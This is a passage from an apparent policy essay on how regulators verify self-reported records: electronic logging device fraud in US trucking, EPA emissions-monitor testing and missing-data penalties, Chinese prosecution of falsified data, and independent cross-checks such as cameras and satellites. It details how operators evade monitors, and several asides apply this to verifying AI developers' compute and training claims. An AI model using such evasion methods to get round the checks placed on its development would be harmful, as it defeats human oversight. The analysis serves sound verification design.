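Drivers for Extra Mile International, a company with 200 trucks, stated in sworn declarations that the company's ELD came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). Court documents and reporting by the trucking magazine Overdrive linked the alleged scheme to the vendor Phoenix ELD. In May 2026 FMCSA removed two other devices, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, which CCJ says shared an address and ownership with Phoenix. In its notice, the agency gave only its usual reason, that the devices did not meet the minimum requirements, so the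 removals do not confirm the drivers' allegations.

*Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports three more cases that the U.S. Department of Transportation, FMCSA's parent department, described in November 2026. The department accused one vendor's support staff of erasing driving time and entering rest periods for drivers who were still on the road. Another vendor allegedly uploaded false logs while an inspector was checking the truck. In the third case, the logs showed speeds of up to 130 miles an hour. A 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour but would take five at 130, so recording the higher speed hides half of the driving time. The department did not name the vendors because it was still investigating.

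It also released a video in which FMCSA's administrator, Derek Barrs, sits beside a driver who telephones for a "new shift". Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* describes the device resetting within seconds, with another 14 hours on the clock. The video is good evidence that at least one such service existed, but it doesn't show how many trucking companies pay for one.

A trucking company can also falsify hours without the vendor's help. After a truck hit a bus in 2022, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the truck driver had been fatigued. His ELD showed two drivers sharing the work that day, but investigators found no evidence of a second driver. The truck driver said his employer, Triton Logistics, had told him that if he ran out of hours, he should stop and call the office, where staff would log him out and log in a new driver so that he could carry on. Lockridge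 reports that FMCSA's review after the crash found other instances of this at the company. This was procedural fraud, much like the second set of paper charts that some British drivers hid.

The NTSB recommended in 2024 that FMCSA require vendors to keep an audit log and produce it on request. The log would record who changed driver logins, licence numbers and the list of active drivers, and when. An inspector looking into Triton might then have seen office staff log in a new driver just as the real one ran out of permitted hours. The recommendation would help less against a dishonest vendor, because the vendor would also keep the audit log.

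To catch the vendor, FMCSA would need evidence of the original record that the vendor could not alter. It could require each device to send the agency a short cryptographic fingerprint of the day's log every night, so that a log changed later would no longer match its fingerprint. The vendor could still falsify entries before the fingerprint was sent. An AI developer that hired its own monitoring company would create a similar problem, because the company storing the record would depend on the developer for its income.

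### How many devices FMCSA has removed

Removals accelerated in 2025, although press counts differ. The figures below come mainly from FMCSA's own notices.

| Period | Devices FMCSA removed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 38 |
| 1 January to 20 May 2026 | 41 |
| 21 May to 11 November 2026 | 16 |
| 12 November 2026 | 121 |

The first two rows add up to the 79 removals since January 2025 that FMCSA (2026) announced on 20 May. Gallagher (2026) gives the figure of 38 for 2025 in *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* and calls it an increase of over 80% on 2024. The individual notices add up to 38 or 39, because FMCSA's *Removed ELDs December 30 2025* (2025) lists five devices for that day and CVSA's *Update on Relevant U.S. Regulations* lists four. The last two rows come from FMCSA's running log, *News and Events* (2026).

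This makes 178 removals in 2026 and 216 since the start of 2025. The true total may be slightly higher, because Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) counts 60 removals in 2026 before the November action, and the table has 57. Some headlines put the November action at 133 devices, but that includes 12 that vendors withdrew themselves.

The 216 removals represent fewer than 216 distinct products, which may not all have been built for cheating. The list has separate entries for the Apple and Android versions of some products, and it counts a device twice if it came back and was removed again. The Department of Transportation said that the November action targeted fraud, but FMCSA gave no reasons for individual devices. Barrs also said that every device on the list should be "actively supported", which suggests that the agency was removing abandoned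 products as well.

*ELD Registration and Certification*, the part of the federal rule on removals, requires FMCSA to send the vendor a written notice explaining its reasons for removing a device. But trucking companies see only the general statement that the device failed to meet the requirements. FMCSA returned one of the 121, Forza ELD, to the list after six days without saying publicly what had been wrong or what the vendor had fixed.

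Customers have up to 60 days to replace a revoked device and must keep their hours on paper or in logging software until then. After the deadline, inspectors can order a driver off the road for still using the device. The delay is fair to companies that bought the device in good faith, but it also gives a company that had been buying false logs up to two months to write them by hand.

### Devices that came back

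Zach Meiborg, who owns a trucking business, told Lockridge that vendors who lose their registration copy their code and start a new company the next week. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs*, FMCSA said it changed the approval process because vendors had been able to register revoked devices again.

Some removed devices returned to the list under the same name. FMCSA (2026) removed PREMIERRIDE LOGS and DSGELOGS on 13 January 2026. It removed DSGELOGS again in May and PREMIERRIDE LOGS in July, with the same model numbers and identifiers, so both must have returned to the list after the first removal. Lockridge (2024), in *FMCSA Revokes 5 ELDs from Registered List*, noted that FMCSA had previously revoked and reinstated two devices in a batch of five it removed in early 2024.

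Other vendors changed their products' names slightly. In May 2025 FMCSA removed eight Gorilla Fleet Safety products, including AllwaysTrack, ELDX, HCSS ELD and LB Technologies FleetTrack HOS, according to FreightWaves' *Eight ELDs Pulled from FMCSA Registry and What Fleets Need to Know*. In March 2026 it removed products from the same vendor including AllwaysTrack ELD, ELDX Pro, HCSS Pro and LB Technologies FleetTrack ELD, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026).

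In October 2025, FMCSA removed Evo ELD's model EVO 1 from its list of registered devices (Overdrive, *Five ELDs revoked from FMCSA's 'Registered Devices' list*, 2025). In July 2026 the agency removed a second model from the same business, which by then had changed its own name to Ev ELD and the device's name from EVO 2 to EV 2.

Removal often lasted only a few months, and the agency's checks let through products it soon had to remove again. This doesn't establish that these vendors were dishonest. The rule allows a device back on the list once the vendor has corrected its faults, and a new version may have failed for a different reason.

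### The new vetting process

On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul of device vetting. Staff now check a vendor's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare each application with the lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. They then approve the application, ask for more information, refer it for further review or deny it.

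These checks should stop a vendor from registering a revoked device again under the same details. But Brandon Wiseman of the consultancy TruckSafe, quoted by Lockridge, points out that FMCSA still does not test devices in a laboratory or on the road. A vendor could therefore submit accurate specifications and clear photographs for a device whose logs the vendor's staff can rewrite.

A vendor could also get past the comparison under a new company name unless FMCSA looked at the software. Many ELD brands share the same code, according to Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026), so removing one brand can leave the same fault on sale under another. Seven vendors on the November list had registered products with the same identifier, WLI001, and four of those products had the same model name, BlueLink, which suggests shared code. It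 isn't improper for a small company to resell somebody else's software, but a hidden editing function in that software could reach the customers of all seven vendors. FMCSA could have found the connection by sorting its own list.

The evidence that vetting has worked is weak so far. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* says that enhanced vetting "purged 42 non-compliant ELDs". That number matches the 38 removals in 2025 plus the four in January 2026, but FMCSA made about 30 of those removals before it announced the new vetting process. PREMIERRIDE LOGS and DSGELOGS both returned to the list after the announcement. However, FMCSA gave no start date for the process, so it may not yet have applied to them. By November 2026 the agency had not said whether it would end self-certification, though it was due to propose changes to the ELD rules that month.

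### Canada's outside testers

Canada requires an accredited outside body to certify each device. Transport Canada publishes which body certified it, when, and against which version of the technical standard. The entry for one BigRoad device shows that CSA Group certified it in March 2023 and that this certification was revoked in January 2024. By then another body, FPInnovations, had also certified it. In May 2026 one of the identifiers under the FPInnovations certificate was revoked, while another remained active. If such a device turned out to allow secret edits, Canadian officials would know which body to ask about the test, while American officials would have only the vendor's declaration.

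Outside testing should catch a device that fails to keep original entries or lets a driver shorten his recorded driving time. It is less likely to catch a vendor whose staff change records later on the server. The vendor could also submit compliant software and alter it after the test, just as a corrupt tachograph workshop can calibrate properly while an auditor watches. A certifier that vendors choose and pay may also be reluctant to fail them.

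The American Trucking Associations seems to accept that one test is not enough. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* summarises its November 2026 proposals, which call for independent certification, followed by regular reviews of each device and audits of the certifiers. Vendors would also have to maintain a verified presence in the United States, where investigators could reach them. Software would check records for impossible distances and file numbers out of sequence, and people would examine whatever it flagged. These checks would probably have caught the truck travelling at 130 miles an hour, but a vendor could evade them by inventing a slower trip.

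The argument that Canada's system works better is based on its design. To measure the difference, researchers would need to know how many logs are false in each country, and inspectors have trouble recognising a false log even when they examine one. Counting revocations would not show which system works better, because a country that revokes many devices may have worse vendors or more active officials.

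### Fewer violations, but no fewer crashes

Accurate logs may not make the roads safer either. Land Line reports that when FMCSA asked for comments on its ELD rules in 2022, it received more than a thousand, many from truckers who argued that the mandate was not improving safety. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found some support for that argument in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021). The mandate changed little for most of the largest trucking companies, which already used electronic logs, so the researchers used them as a comparison group for small companies and owner-drivers, many of whom had to switch from paper logs.

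Once enforcement began, small operators violated the hours rules less often. Their crashes did not fall, and inspectors cited them more often for unsafe driving, such as speeding. Drivers who could no longer work extra hours probably tried to cover the same distance in less time. In 11 hours a truck can travel 660 miles at 60 miles an hour, or 770 at 70. The ELD made it harder to hide long hours but did not change drivers' deadlines, and many drivers are paid by the mile. Similarly, a developer could stay within a limit on training FLOP but find a more efficient way to train the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

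The comparison assumes that large and small companies would otherwise have followed similar trends. Serious crashes are also rare enough that a small improvement could go unnoticed. The fall in hours violations is harder to interpret than the other results. Inspectors find most of these violations by reading the logs, so a driver with a well-falsified log would appear to comply. Crashes and speeding leave evidence outside the ELD, so a vendor cannot erase them by editing the log.

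## Testing the instrument and charging for missing data: power-plant emissions monitors

American regulators put an electronic log on the approved list without testing it, but they make a power plant test its emissions monitor for as long as it is in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires some of these tests every day. When a monitor stops working, the plant must report assumed emissions for the missing hours, which rise the longer the monitor is down. This discourages a plant from breaking its monitor but does much less to stop the plant from making it read slightly low.

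### What the monitor does and why the plant runs it

The rules are in Part 75 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which EPA first published in 1993. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that they support a system of tradable permits. EPA caps the total sulphur dioxide that power plants may emit and divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. At the end of the year, a plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it reported. If it has too few, it pays a penalty and gives up some of its future allowances. The plant therefore has one more allowance to sell, or one fewer to buy, for every ton its monitor misses.

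In most continuous emissions monitoring systems (CEMS), a probe in the stack draws off a stream of gas, and a pump sends it through a sample line to an analyser in a nearby shelter. The analyser measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in parts per million (ppm). Another instrument in the stack measures how fast the gas flows. The plant's computer averages the readings for each hour and multiplies concentration by flow to get the weight emitted. An hour normally counts only if the system has at least one valid reading from each 15-minute quarter.

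Suppose a coal-fired unit emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour, at a concentration of 200 ppm. If the analyser reads 190 ppm, the computer records 0.95 tons an hour. Over a year of continuous running, the plant would underreport its emissions by 438 tons.

The plant owns the equipment, and its staff or contractors run it, because the probe sits in hot, dirty gas, the analyser needs daily attention, and the plant uses the readings to track its allowances. The company must name a representative responsible for the accuracy of the data. But the people who maintain the monitor can also change its settings, much like the workshops that calibrate tachographs.

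Coal-fired plants, with few exceptions, have to use continuous emission monitoring systems (CEMS) for sulphur dioxide, while many oil and gas plants can instead calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn. EPA doesn't require a particular design. The standard is whether the system works once installed, according to EPA's *Overview* (2015), a chapter of its guide to removing bias from these systems. The plant submits a monitoring plan, runs the certification tests and applies for approval. If regulators don't object within the next 120 days, a system that passed its tests is certified by default. A plant that later replaces the analyser has to certify the system again.

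### Checking the analyser against known gas

Every day that the unit runs, the plant feeds the analyser two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero and one higher. The error is the gap between the known value and the reading, as a percentage of the instrument's span, which is roughly the highest concentration it should ever need to measure:

calibration error = |known value − reading| ÷ span × 100.

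The error limit for a sulphur dioxide monitor is normally 5% of its span. With a span of 500 ppm, a monitor that reads 430 ppm when it receives gas at 450 ppm has an error of 4% and passes. This standard is loose for a unit with fairly clean gas, because an error of 25 ppm would still pass, although it is 12.5% of a true concentration of 200 ppm.

The plant also runs a stricter test, the linearity check, in each quarter when the unit operates for at least 168 hours. It uses three gases, at low, middle and high points of the span, and the average reading for each must normally be within 5% of that gas's concentration. For a gas at 275 ppm, that allows an error of about 14 ppm. A monitor that reads 25 ppm low throughout its range would pass the daily test but fail this one.

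A monitor that fails either test is "out of control", and the plant can't use the monitor's readings until it has fixed the problem. The plant can't avoid a bad result by putting off a quarterly or annual test, because readings also become invalid if it misses the deadline, though it may get a short grace period.

Both checks use bottled gas, so neither can show whether the probe is in a part of the stack where the gas happens to be cleaner than average. The bottled gas goes through the plant's own sampling system and analyser. Where possible, the plant has to inject it at the tip of the probe, so that the test also covers leaks in the sample line. EPA's *Bias and Quality Assurance Programs* (2015), another chapter of the same guide, reports that most certified systems pass a gas check easily.

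### The test against a separate instrument

Once or twice a year, if the unit runs steadily, a tester brings separate equipment to the stack and measures the same gas at the same time as the plant's monitor. EPA calls this a relative accuracy test audit (RATA). The tester makes at least nine comparisons of 21 minutes or more each, so the test can take little more than three hours. The unit runs at its normal load and on its normal fuel during the test.

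EPA's guide compares how independent the different checks are from the system they are checking:

| Check | Sampling | Analysis | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled gas | Same | Same | Independent |
| RATA for gases | Independent | Same or independent | Independent |
| Calculation from fuel and plant data | Independent | Independent | Independent |

The tester usually samples at three or more points across the stack, which can reveal a badly placed probe. However, EPA lets the tester use the same type of analyser as the plant, so both could make the same error. The tester's calibration gas must come from a different set of cylinders than the plant's. The legal text, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, also requires any certified gas used in these tests to come from a producer in an EPA verification programme. If a cylinder's label were wrong, the tester could mistake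 an accurate monitor for a faulty one, or the reverse.

To score the monitor, the tester first subtracts each of its readings from the matching reference value and averages the differences. The next step is to calculate a margin for random error, called the confidence coefficient:

confidence coefficient = t × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of runs.

For nine runs, t is 2.306. The final score is

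relative accuracy = (|mean difference| + confidence coefficient) ÷ mean reference value × 100.

For example, suppose the reference averages 200 ppm, the monitor averages 190 ppm, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 6 ÷ 3, or about 4.6 ppm. Relative accuracy is then (10 + 4.6) ÷ 200, or 7.3%. The limit is 10%, so the monitor passes. Monitors that score 7.5% or lower are tested annually instead of half-yearly, so this one's next test is due in a year.

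### Correcting a monitor that reads low

Before EPA introduced Part 75, regulators relied on the accuracy score alone. A monitor that always read 9% low could pass a 10% standard, and the plant could keep reporting 9% too little. Part 75 added a bias test, which uses the same nine comparisons. A monitor fails if the mean difference is larger than the confidence coefficient. The monitor in the example fails because its mean difference is 10 ppm and its confidence coefficient is only 4.6.

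The plant can then find and remove the cause, which EPA prefers, or multiply all later readings by a bias adjustment factor:

bias adjustment factor = 1 + |mean difference| ÷ mean monitor reading.

Here the factor is 1 + 10 ÷ 190, or about 1.053, which raises a reading of 190 ppm to 200. It applies until the next test. At concentrations of 250 ppm or below, a plant may instead use a default factor of 1.111, but that would raise 190 ppm to 211 and require the plant to surrender more allowances. EPA says the adjustment is usually 3–4% when a plant has not corrected the underlying bias.

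The test checks only for low readings. A monitor that reads high can stay in use without a correction as long as its accuracy score is within the limit. EPA can leave those errors to the plant, which loses allowances because of them and so has a strong reason to fix the instrument.

The correction applies only from the hour after the test. If the monitor began reading 5% low six months earlier, the plant would keep the benefit of about 219 unreported tons. Applying the correction back to the last test the monitor passed would remove that gain, but it would also charge some plants for months in which their monitors were accurate.

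### Electronic reports and automatic screening

Plants have 30 days after each quarter ends to send EPA their hourly data, operating data, and test results. Before submitting, a plant runs its report through EPA's software, which lists errors to correct. A critical error keeps the report out of EPA's official database until an analyst and the plant have resolved it. EPA says the vast majority of official reports arrive without errors.

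This is good evidence that the reports are complete and consistent, but weaker evidence that they are true. The software gives plants immediate feedback, so a dishonest plant can find out whether its false figures will be accepted.

EPA runs additional checks after it receives the data, for instance to see whether plants have correctly applied the rules for missing hours. Another program selects plants for a visit based on signs of a leaking probe, repeated test failures, long periods without data and badly set spans. FMCSA could not do the same with electronic logs because it does not routinely collect them.

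One required check compares gas flow with the unit's output, because a unit should produce roughly the same volume of gas each time it generates a given amount of electricity. Every quarter, the plant's computer divides flow by output and compares the result with the ratio from the last successful flow test. For larger units, the average deviation can't exceed 15%, or 10% if the plant has adjusted its flow data for bias. A flow monitor that suddenly read a third too low would fail, but one that read 5% low could pass.

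State and local agencies carry out most of the visits. In the simplest visits, inspectors look at the equipment and records and watch a daily calibration. In more thorough ones, they also watch a linearity check or a RATA. In the most demanding, the agency's own staff perform one of these tests, but some agencies lack the equipment or expertise. The plant normally schedules its RATA and gives the state and EPA's regional office at least 21 days' notice, unless they have waived this. The notice lets officials attend, but the plant can also prepare. Tachograph workshops could not prepare for the Dutch inspectors, who arrived unannounced after a calibration.

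### Charging for missing hours

A plant must report emissions for every hour it burns fuel, even when its monitor isn't working. It may then use a certified backup monitor or a reference test. If it has neither, its computer fills in a value under rules called missing-data substitution.

How harsh the value is depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, the percentage of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the federal government's online text of these rules, sets out the following tiers for sulphur dioxide:

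| Availability | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
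| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The maximum potential concentration is the plant's estimate of the most the unit could emit, based on a default value, fuel samples or past measurements. The 90th percentile is the level that 90% of recent hours did not exceed.

The same coal unit, still emitting one ton an hour at 200 ppm, shows how the charge grows. Its monitor has valid data for 8,500 of the last 8,760 hours, or 97%. In the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 240 ppm, the 95th percentile was 260 and the highest reading was 320. The maximum potential concentration is 800 ppm. The monitor then fails for 30 days (720 hours), while the flow monitor keeps working.

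Availability falls with each missing hour, assuming that the hours dropping out of the calculation all had valid data. For the first 178 hours it remains at 95% or more, so the plant reports 240 ppm. For the next 438 hours it reports 260 ppm, and for the last 104 it reports 320. The total is

178 × 1.2 + 438 × 1.3 + 104 × 1.6 ≈ 949 tons.

The unit actually emitted 720 tons, so the plant has to surrender 229 extra allowances because of the outage. If the monitor stayed broken for 90 days, its availability would drop below 80% after 1,492 hours, and the plant would have to report 800 ppm for the remaining 668 hours. It would report about 4,857 tons, more than twice the 2,160 it emitted.

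The outage also makes later gaps more expensive. After the 30-day failure, the monitor's availability is only 88.8%. If it fails again for one hour, the plant has to report the highest value from the last 720 valid hours instead of the average of the neighbouring hours. A plant can avoid much of this by keeping a backup monitor. EPA warns that trying to save money on a backup could be expensive.

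EPA doesn't have to prove that anybody broke the monitor on purpose, so it avoids the problem prosecutors have with truck drivers who destroy their smartcards. A plant whose monitor breaks by accident also pays, but it can reduce its bill by repairing the monitor quickly.

This way of filling in missing data suits a quantity with a known maximum. Regulators enforcing a limit on training FLOP could assume that chips ran at peak speed during any hour without a valid record. If a developer's chips normally reach 40% of their peak, each missing hour would count as two and a half hours of normal use. Under a rule that bans certain training data, there is no obvious number to substitute for a missing record.

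### When breaking the monitor could still pay

The penalty for missing data is weak when gaps are short. A monitor can be out for up to 5% of the time, or 438 hours a year, without leaving the top tier. If no gap lasts more than 24 hours, the plant fills each one with the average of the hours on either side. A plant that burned dirtier coal for a day while its monitor was out would therefore report the emissions of the cleaner coal it burned before and after. EPA could look for this by comparing gaps with fuel records, but a few such days might look like coincidence.

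Plants with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the gas have less room for this. They must have operating data showing that the equipment was working properly during the gap, or report the maximum potential concentration. If they have the data, the two lowest tiers are milder. Below 80% availability, they report the greater of the highest concentration expected with the equipment running and 1.25 times the highest recent controlled value. In the example, this could be 400 ppm instead of 800.

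New monitors also get more lenient treatment. Until a sulphur dioxide monitor has recorded 720 valid hours, the plant fills a gap of any length with the average of the hours before and after it. This prevents a few early faults from producing a large bill, but the charge doesn't yet discourage long outages.

The rule makes losing data unprofitable only if allowances are expensive enough. At $500 each, the 229 extra allowances in the 30-day example would cost $114,500. At $1 each, they would cost $229, which might be less than the cost of fixing the monitor.

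### Readings that are low but believable

A plant that wanted to cheat would do better to keep the monitor running and have it read a little low, because missing-data substitution does not apply to hours with apparently valid readings. If the unit in the example under-reported by 3% for a year, it would save about 263 allowances, slightly more than it would lose through the 30-day outage.

The annual test could miss an error of this size. Suppose the monitor averages 6 ppm below a reference of 200 ppm, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 8 ppm. The confidence coefficient is about 6.1 ppm, slightly more than the average difference, so the monitor passes the bias test. Its accuracy score is about 6.1%, low enough to qualify it for annual testing.

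A noisier monitor can pass the bias test with a larger error. If the mean difference is 10 ppm and the standard deviation is 15, the confidence coefficient rises to 11.5 ppm, and the monitor passes even though it reads 5% low. Its accuracy score is 10.8%, which is over the usual limit, but where the reference averages 250 ppm or less, EPA also accepts any monitor with a mean difference of 15 ppm or less. Because this monitor's difference is also below 12 ppm, it qualifies for annual testing too.

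EPA describes the bias test as "very forgiving". It finds low bias only when there is less than a 2.5% probability that the readings were low by chance. This protects honest operators from a false finding but lets some biased monitors pass. With 36 comparison runs and the same scatter of 15 ppm, the margin would shrink to about 5 ppm and the test would catch the 10 ppm error, but it would take at least four times as long.

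The tester has some discretion too. A tester who does more than nine runs can leave up to three out of the calculation, as long as nine remain. The plant still has to report the rejected runs, so an inspector can check whether they were the ones in which the monitor did worst. EPA mentions testing firms that skip a required check or work sloppily. Plants commonly hire the testing firms, so the firms have the same conflict of interest as tachograph workshops.

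Tampering between tests is harder to rule out. Someone with access to the monitor or its software could lower the readings on ordinary days and restore the correct settings for an inspection. The daily calibration makes this more difficult, but the plant's own staff perform it and keep the records. The owner of Berkshire Power, a Massachusetts plant, pleaded guilty in 2016 to tampering with its monitors, so the required tests do not always deter tampering.

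An auditor can check the monitor more independently by estimating emissions from the plant's fuel, because coal with a known sulphur content produces a predictable amount of sulphur dioxide. But EPA cautions that the coal sample may not represent what the plant burned and that the calculation depends on many assumptions. An auditor could use this method to detect a monitor that missed half of the emissions, but probably not one that missed 3%.

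### How far to trust the American figures

The tests are good evidence that most monitors are accurate when checked. In most cases a plant has to meet a 10% accuracy standard, and when a test finds that a monitor reads low, the correction is usually only a few per cent. Accidental errors should also show up fairly quickly, because the plant calibrates the monitor daily and loses allowances when the monitor reads high.

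There is much less evidence on deliberate cheating. The accuracy tests cover a few hours a year, on dates the plant usually knows in advance, and the automatic screening relies on data the plant supplies, so neither can establish how many plants underreport on other days. Researchers need measurements from outside the plant, such as satellite readings of its plume, to estimate that.

The substitution rules have not changed recently. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) dates the latest revision of Part 75 to January 2008, but the legal text lists amendments to the missing-data sections in March 2011. As of 9 July 2026, it listed no later amendments to the general provisions or the tiers for sulphur dioxide.

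### Criminal liability in China

In China, a major polluter commits a crime if it falsifies automatic monitoring data or interferes with the monitoring equipment while discharging pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. This rule comes from an interpretation of the criminal law that the country's highest court and chief prosecutor's office brought into force in January 2017, and they kept the rule when they revised the interpretation in 2023. The offence carries up to three years in prison, and longer in serious cases. Prosecutors do not have to prove how many tons the plant concealed, which would be difficult if its only continuous record had been falsified.

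Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has also covered staff of environmental monitoring firms who deliberately supply false documents. A plant's readings may depend on these outside contractors, who could otherwise treat a false test report as the customer's problem.

Prison is a much greater threat to a plant manager than the loss of a few hundred allowances, but only if investigators find the falsification and can prove who did it. The American charge for missing data requires no such detection or proof. A regulator could both charge automatically for hours without a valid reading and prosecute anyone who falsifies readings.

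## Checking the record against evidence the operator does not control

To escape detection, a false record has to agree with every other trace of the same activity. A truck that made a trip also burned fuel, passed cameras and toll booths, and delivered goods to a customer who signed for them. A power plant that burned coal also bought the coal, sold electricity and put sulphur dioxide into the air. EPA's automatic screening mostly compares one figure from the plant with another, so a careful cheat can make them match. Making them match is much harder when somebody else collects the second figure.

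### Journeys that could not have happened

According to Anderson, British inspectors in the 1990s caught most tachograph tampering by noticing an impossible journey rather than a fault in the equipment. For example, a record showing 600 km for a drive from Dundee to Southampton must be false, because the road is about 800 km long. An inspector can spot this without knowing how the driver falsified the distance, so the method still works against a tampering device that nobody has seen before. It works less well against small falsifications. A tachograph that under-recorded by 3% would show 776 km for the same trip, and a slightly shorter route could explain that.

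Sometimes the independent evidence is what inspectors see for themselves. Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) describes a 40-tonne truck that British officials stopped in Lancashire. Its digital tachograph had recorded no driving at the time the truck entered the check site. Examiners found a magnet on the sensor at the gearbox, and the driver pleaded guilty to falsifying data.

Remote reading lets inspectors make this comparison without stopping the truck. *Pilots DSRC smart tacho* (2021), a video from the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT), shows officers beside a motorway testing equipment that reads the smart tachographs of passing trucks. A senior inspector says that a speed reading of zero from a moving truck is one sign of possible manipulation. The tachograph may have accepted the false signal and logged no fault, but the officer can see the truck moving. However,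 a driver who knows where the inspectors are can record honestly until he has passed them.

Cameras cover more of the road. Britain first installed number-plate cameras around London to make IRA bombings harder, and later extended the network across the country. *Monitoring and Metering* explains that officials sample journeys from a company's records and look for the trucks in the camera database. If a tachograph shows a truck at rest from noon until one, but a camera photographed it on a motorway at half past twelve, officials examine the company's operations more closely.

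Italian police use the times when trucks pass motorway toll booths to prosecute drivers for speeding. A truck that covers 250 km between two booths in two hours has averaged 125 km/h, well over the 100 km/h that Anderson gives as the European limit. Drivers have adapted, and Anderson notes that trucks often park just before the booths. Waiting for half an hour would bring this driver's average down to 100 km/h. He would still have broken the speed limit, but he would have lost the time he gained by speeding, unless he could count the stop as one of his compulsory breaks.

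Dutch inspectors prefer to visit the haulage company and compare its tachograph data with delivery documents, timesheets and fuel records. These records describe the trip in more detail than a camera can, but the company holds them. A driver who works between France and the Netherlands can keep his papers at a French depot, where Dutch inspectors cannot get them. Some American vendors of electronic logs allegedly alter the shipping papers to match a false log. The customer and the filling station may still have their own copies, so inspectors can learn more by asking them than by rereading the haulier's files.

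Each trace reveals only certain kinds of cheating. Number-plate cameras would not expose ghosting, because the trucks followed the routes recorded on their charts. Payroll records could expose it by showing that the company pays two drivers for work that legally requires four. Germany therefore uses fleet management systems that compare tachograph data with fuel, delivery and sometimes payroll records, along with data from a road charge for heavy trucks.

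### Comparing a street's electricity with its bills

Power companies that sell prepaid electricity use a similar check for theft. The company has its own meter on the feeder, a cable that supplies a group of perhaps 30 houses, and compares the electricity that went into the cable with the amount those households paid for. If more went in than they bought, somebody may have tampered with a meter or connected a wire to the cable.

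The comparison is noisy. Customers stockpile prepaid credit, so sales in any month differ from consumption. The staff who read the feeder meter also lie about when they read it. Suppose that 30 houses use 10 kWh a day each, or 9,000 kWh in a 30-day month. If one household steals all of its electricity, 300 kWh are missing. Reading the feeder meter a day late creates the same 300 kWh gap without any theft, because the meter has counted an extra day's supply for the whole street.

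Even a real shortfall does not identify the thief, because the feeder meter records only the total for the street. Anderson concludes that the comparison helps power companies find leads for investigators and check their own accounts, but is useful for little else. Repeating the comparison each month should help distinguish theft from other causes, because customers eventually use hoarded credit and a late reading shortens the next month's reading period, whereas a thief's consumption goes missing every month. A verifier could compare the electricity entering an AI data centre with the work its owner declares, but would face similar uncertainty.

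### Chinese power plants and a satellite

Researchers had an unusual opportunity to check emissions monitors at Chinese power plants from outside. From the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to post hourly monitor readings on public websites. Tighter sulphur dioxide limits then took effect for existing coal plants on 1 July 2014. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of gas to 200 in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", mostly polluted and densely populated areas around Beijing and the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas.

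Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' reports with measurements from a NASA satellite. They had monitor data for 256 plants in four provinces, but limited the comparison to 35 fairly isolated ones because the satellite can't separate one chimney's emissions from its neighbours'. Each of the 35 accounted for at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 km. They averaged the satellite readings within 35 km of each plant for every month from November 2013 to July 2016.

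They then estimated how much each set of readings changed at the deadline, using this model:

log(sulphur dioxide) = α × after deadline + plant-and-year effect + calendar-month effect + weather + error.

"After deadline" is 1 from July 2014 and 0 before. The plant-and-year effect accounts for some plants being dirtier than others and for any variation from year to year at each plant. The calendar-month effect removes the usual seasonal pattern, and the weather terms apply only to the satellite data. α is the remaining change at the deadline.

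| Isolated plants | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All | −37% | −18% |
| Outside key regions | −33% | −21% |
| In key regions | −51% | No significant change |

These percentages are changes in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. The 51% corresponds to an actual fall of about 40%.

Outside the key regions, the satellite and monitor readings broadly agree. The satellite readings should fall by less, because the air around a plant also contains sulphur dioxide from other places. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both sets of readings fell by about 27%.

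In the key regions, the monitors recorded a larger fall, but the satellite readings did not change. If the two sources had been related as they were elsewhere, the satellite readings would have dropped by about 33%. Karplus and colleagues suggest that plants facing the toughest limit may have falsified or omitted data. Penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, so managers who couldn't meet it had an incentive to misreport.

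They also looked at gaps in the data, averaging 19 days, when plants said their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions after the deadline, plants reported much better compliance after a gap than before it. Elsewhere, gaps made little difference. This pattern fits falsification, but plants could also have used the gaps to repair or improve their equipment.

The mismatch has other possible explanations. A plant may have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitor, in which case every reading it reported could be accurate. Pollution from nearby factories might have risen and hidden a real improvement. The researchers found no significant increase at those factories, but they had to rely on the factories' own monitors, which might also have been wrong. Their results were similar when they excluded the winter months, when heating boilers run.

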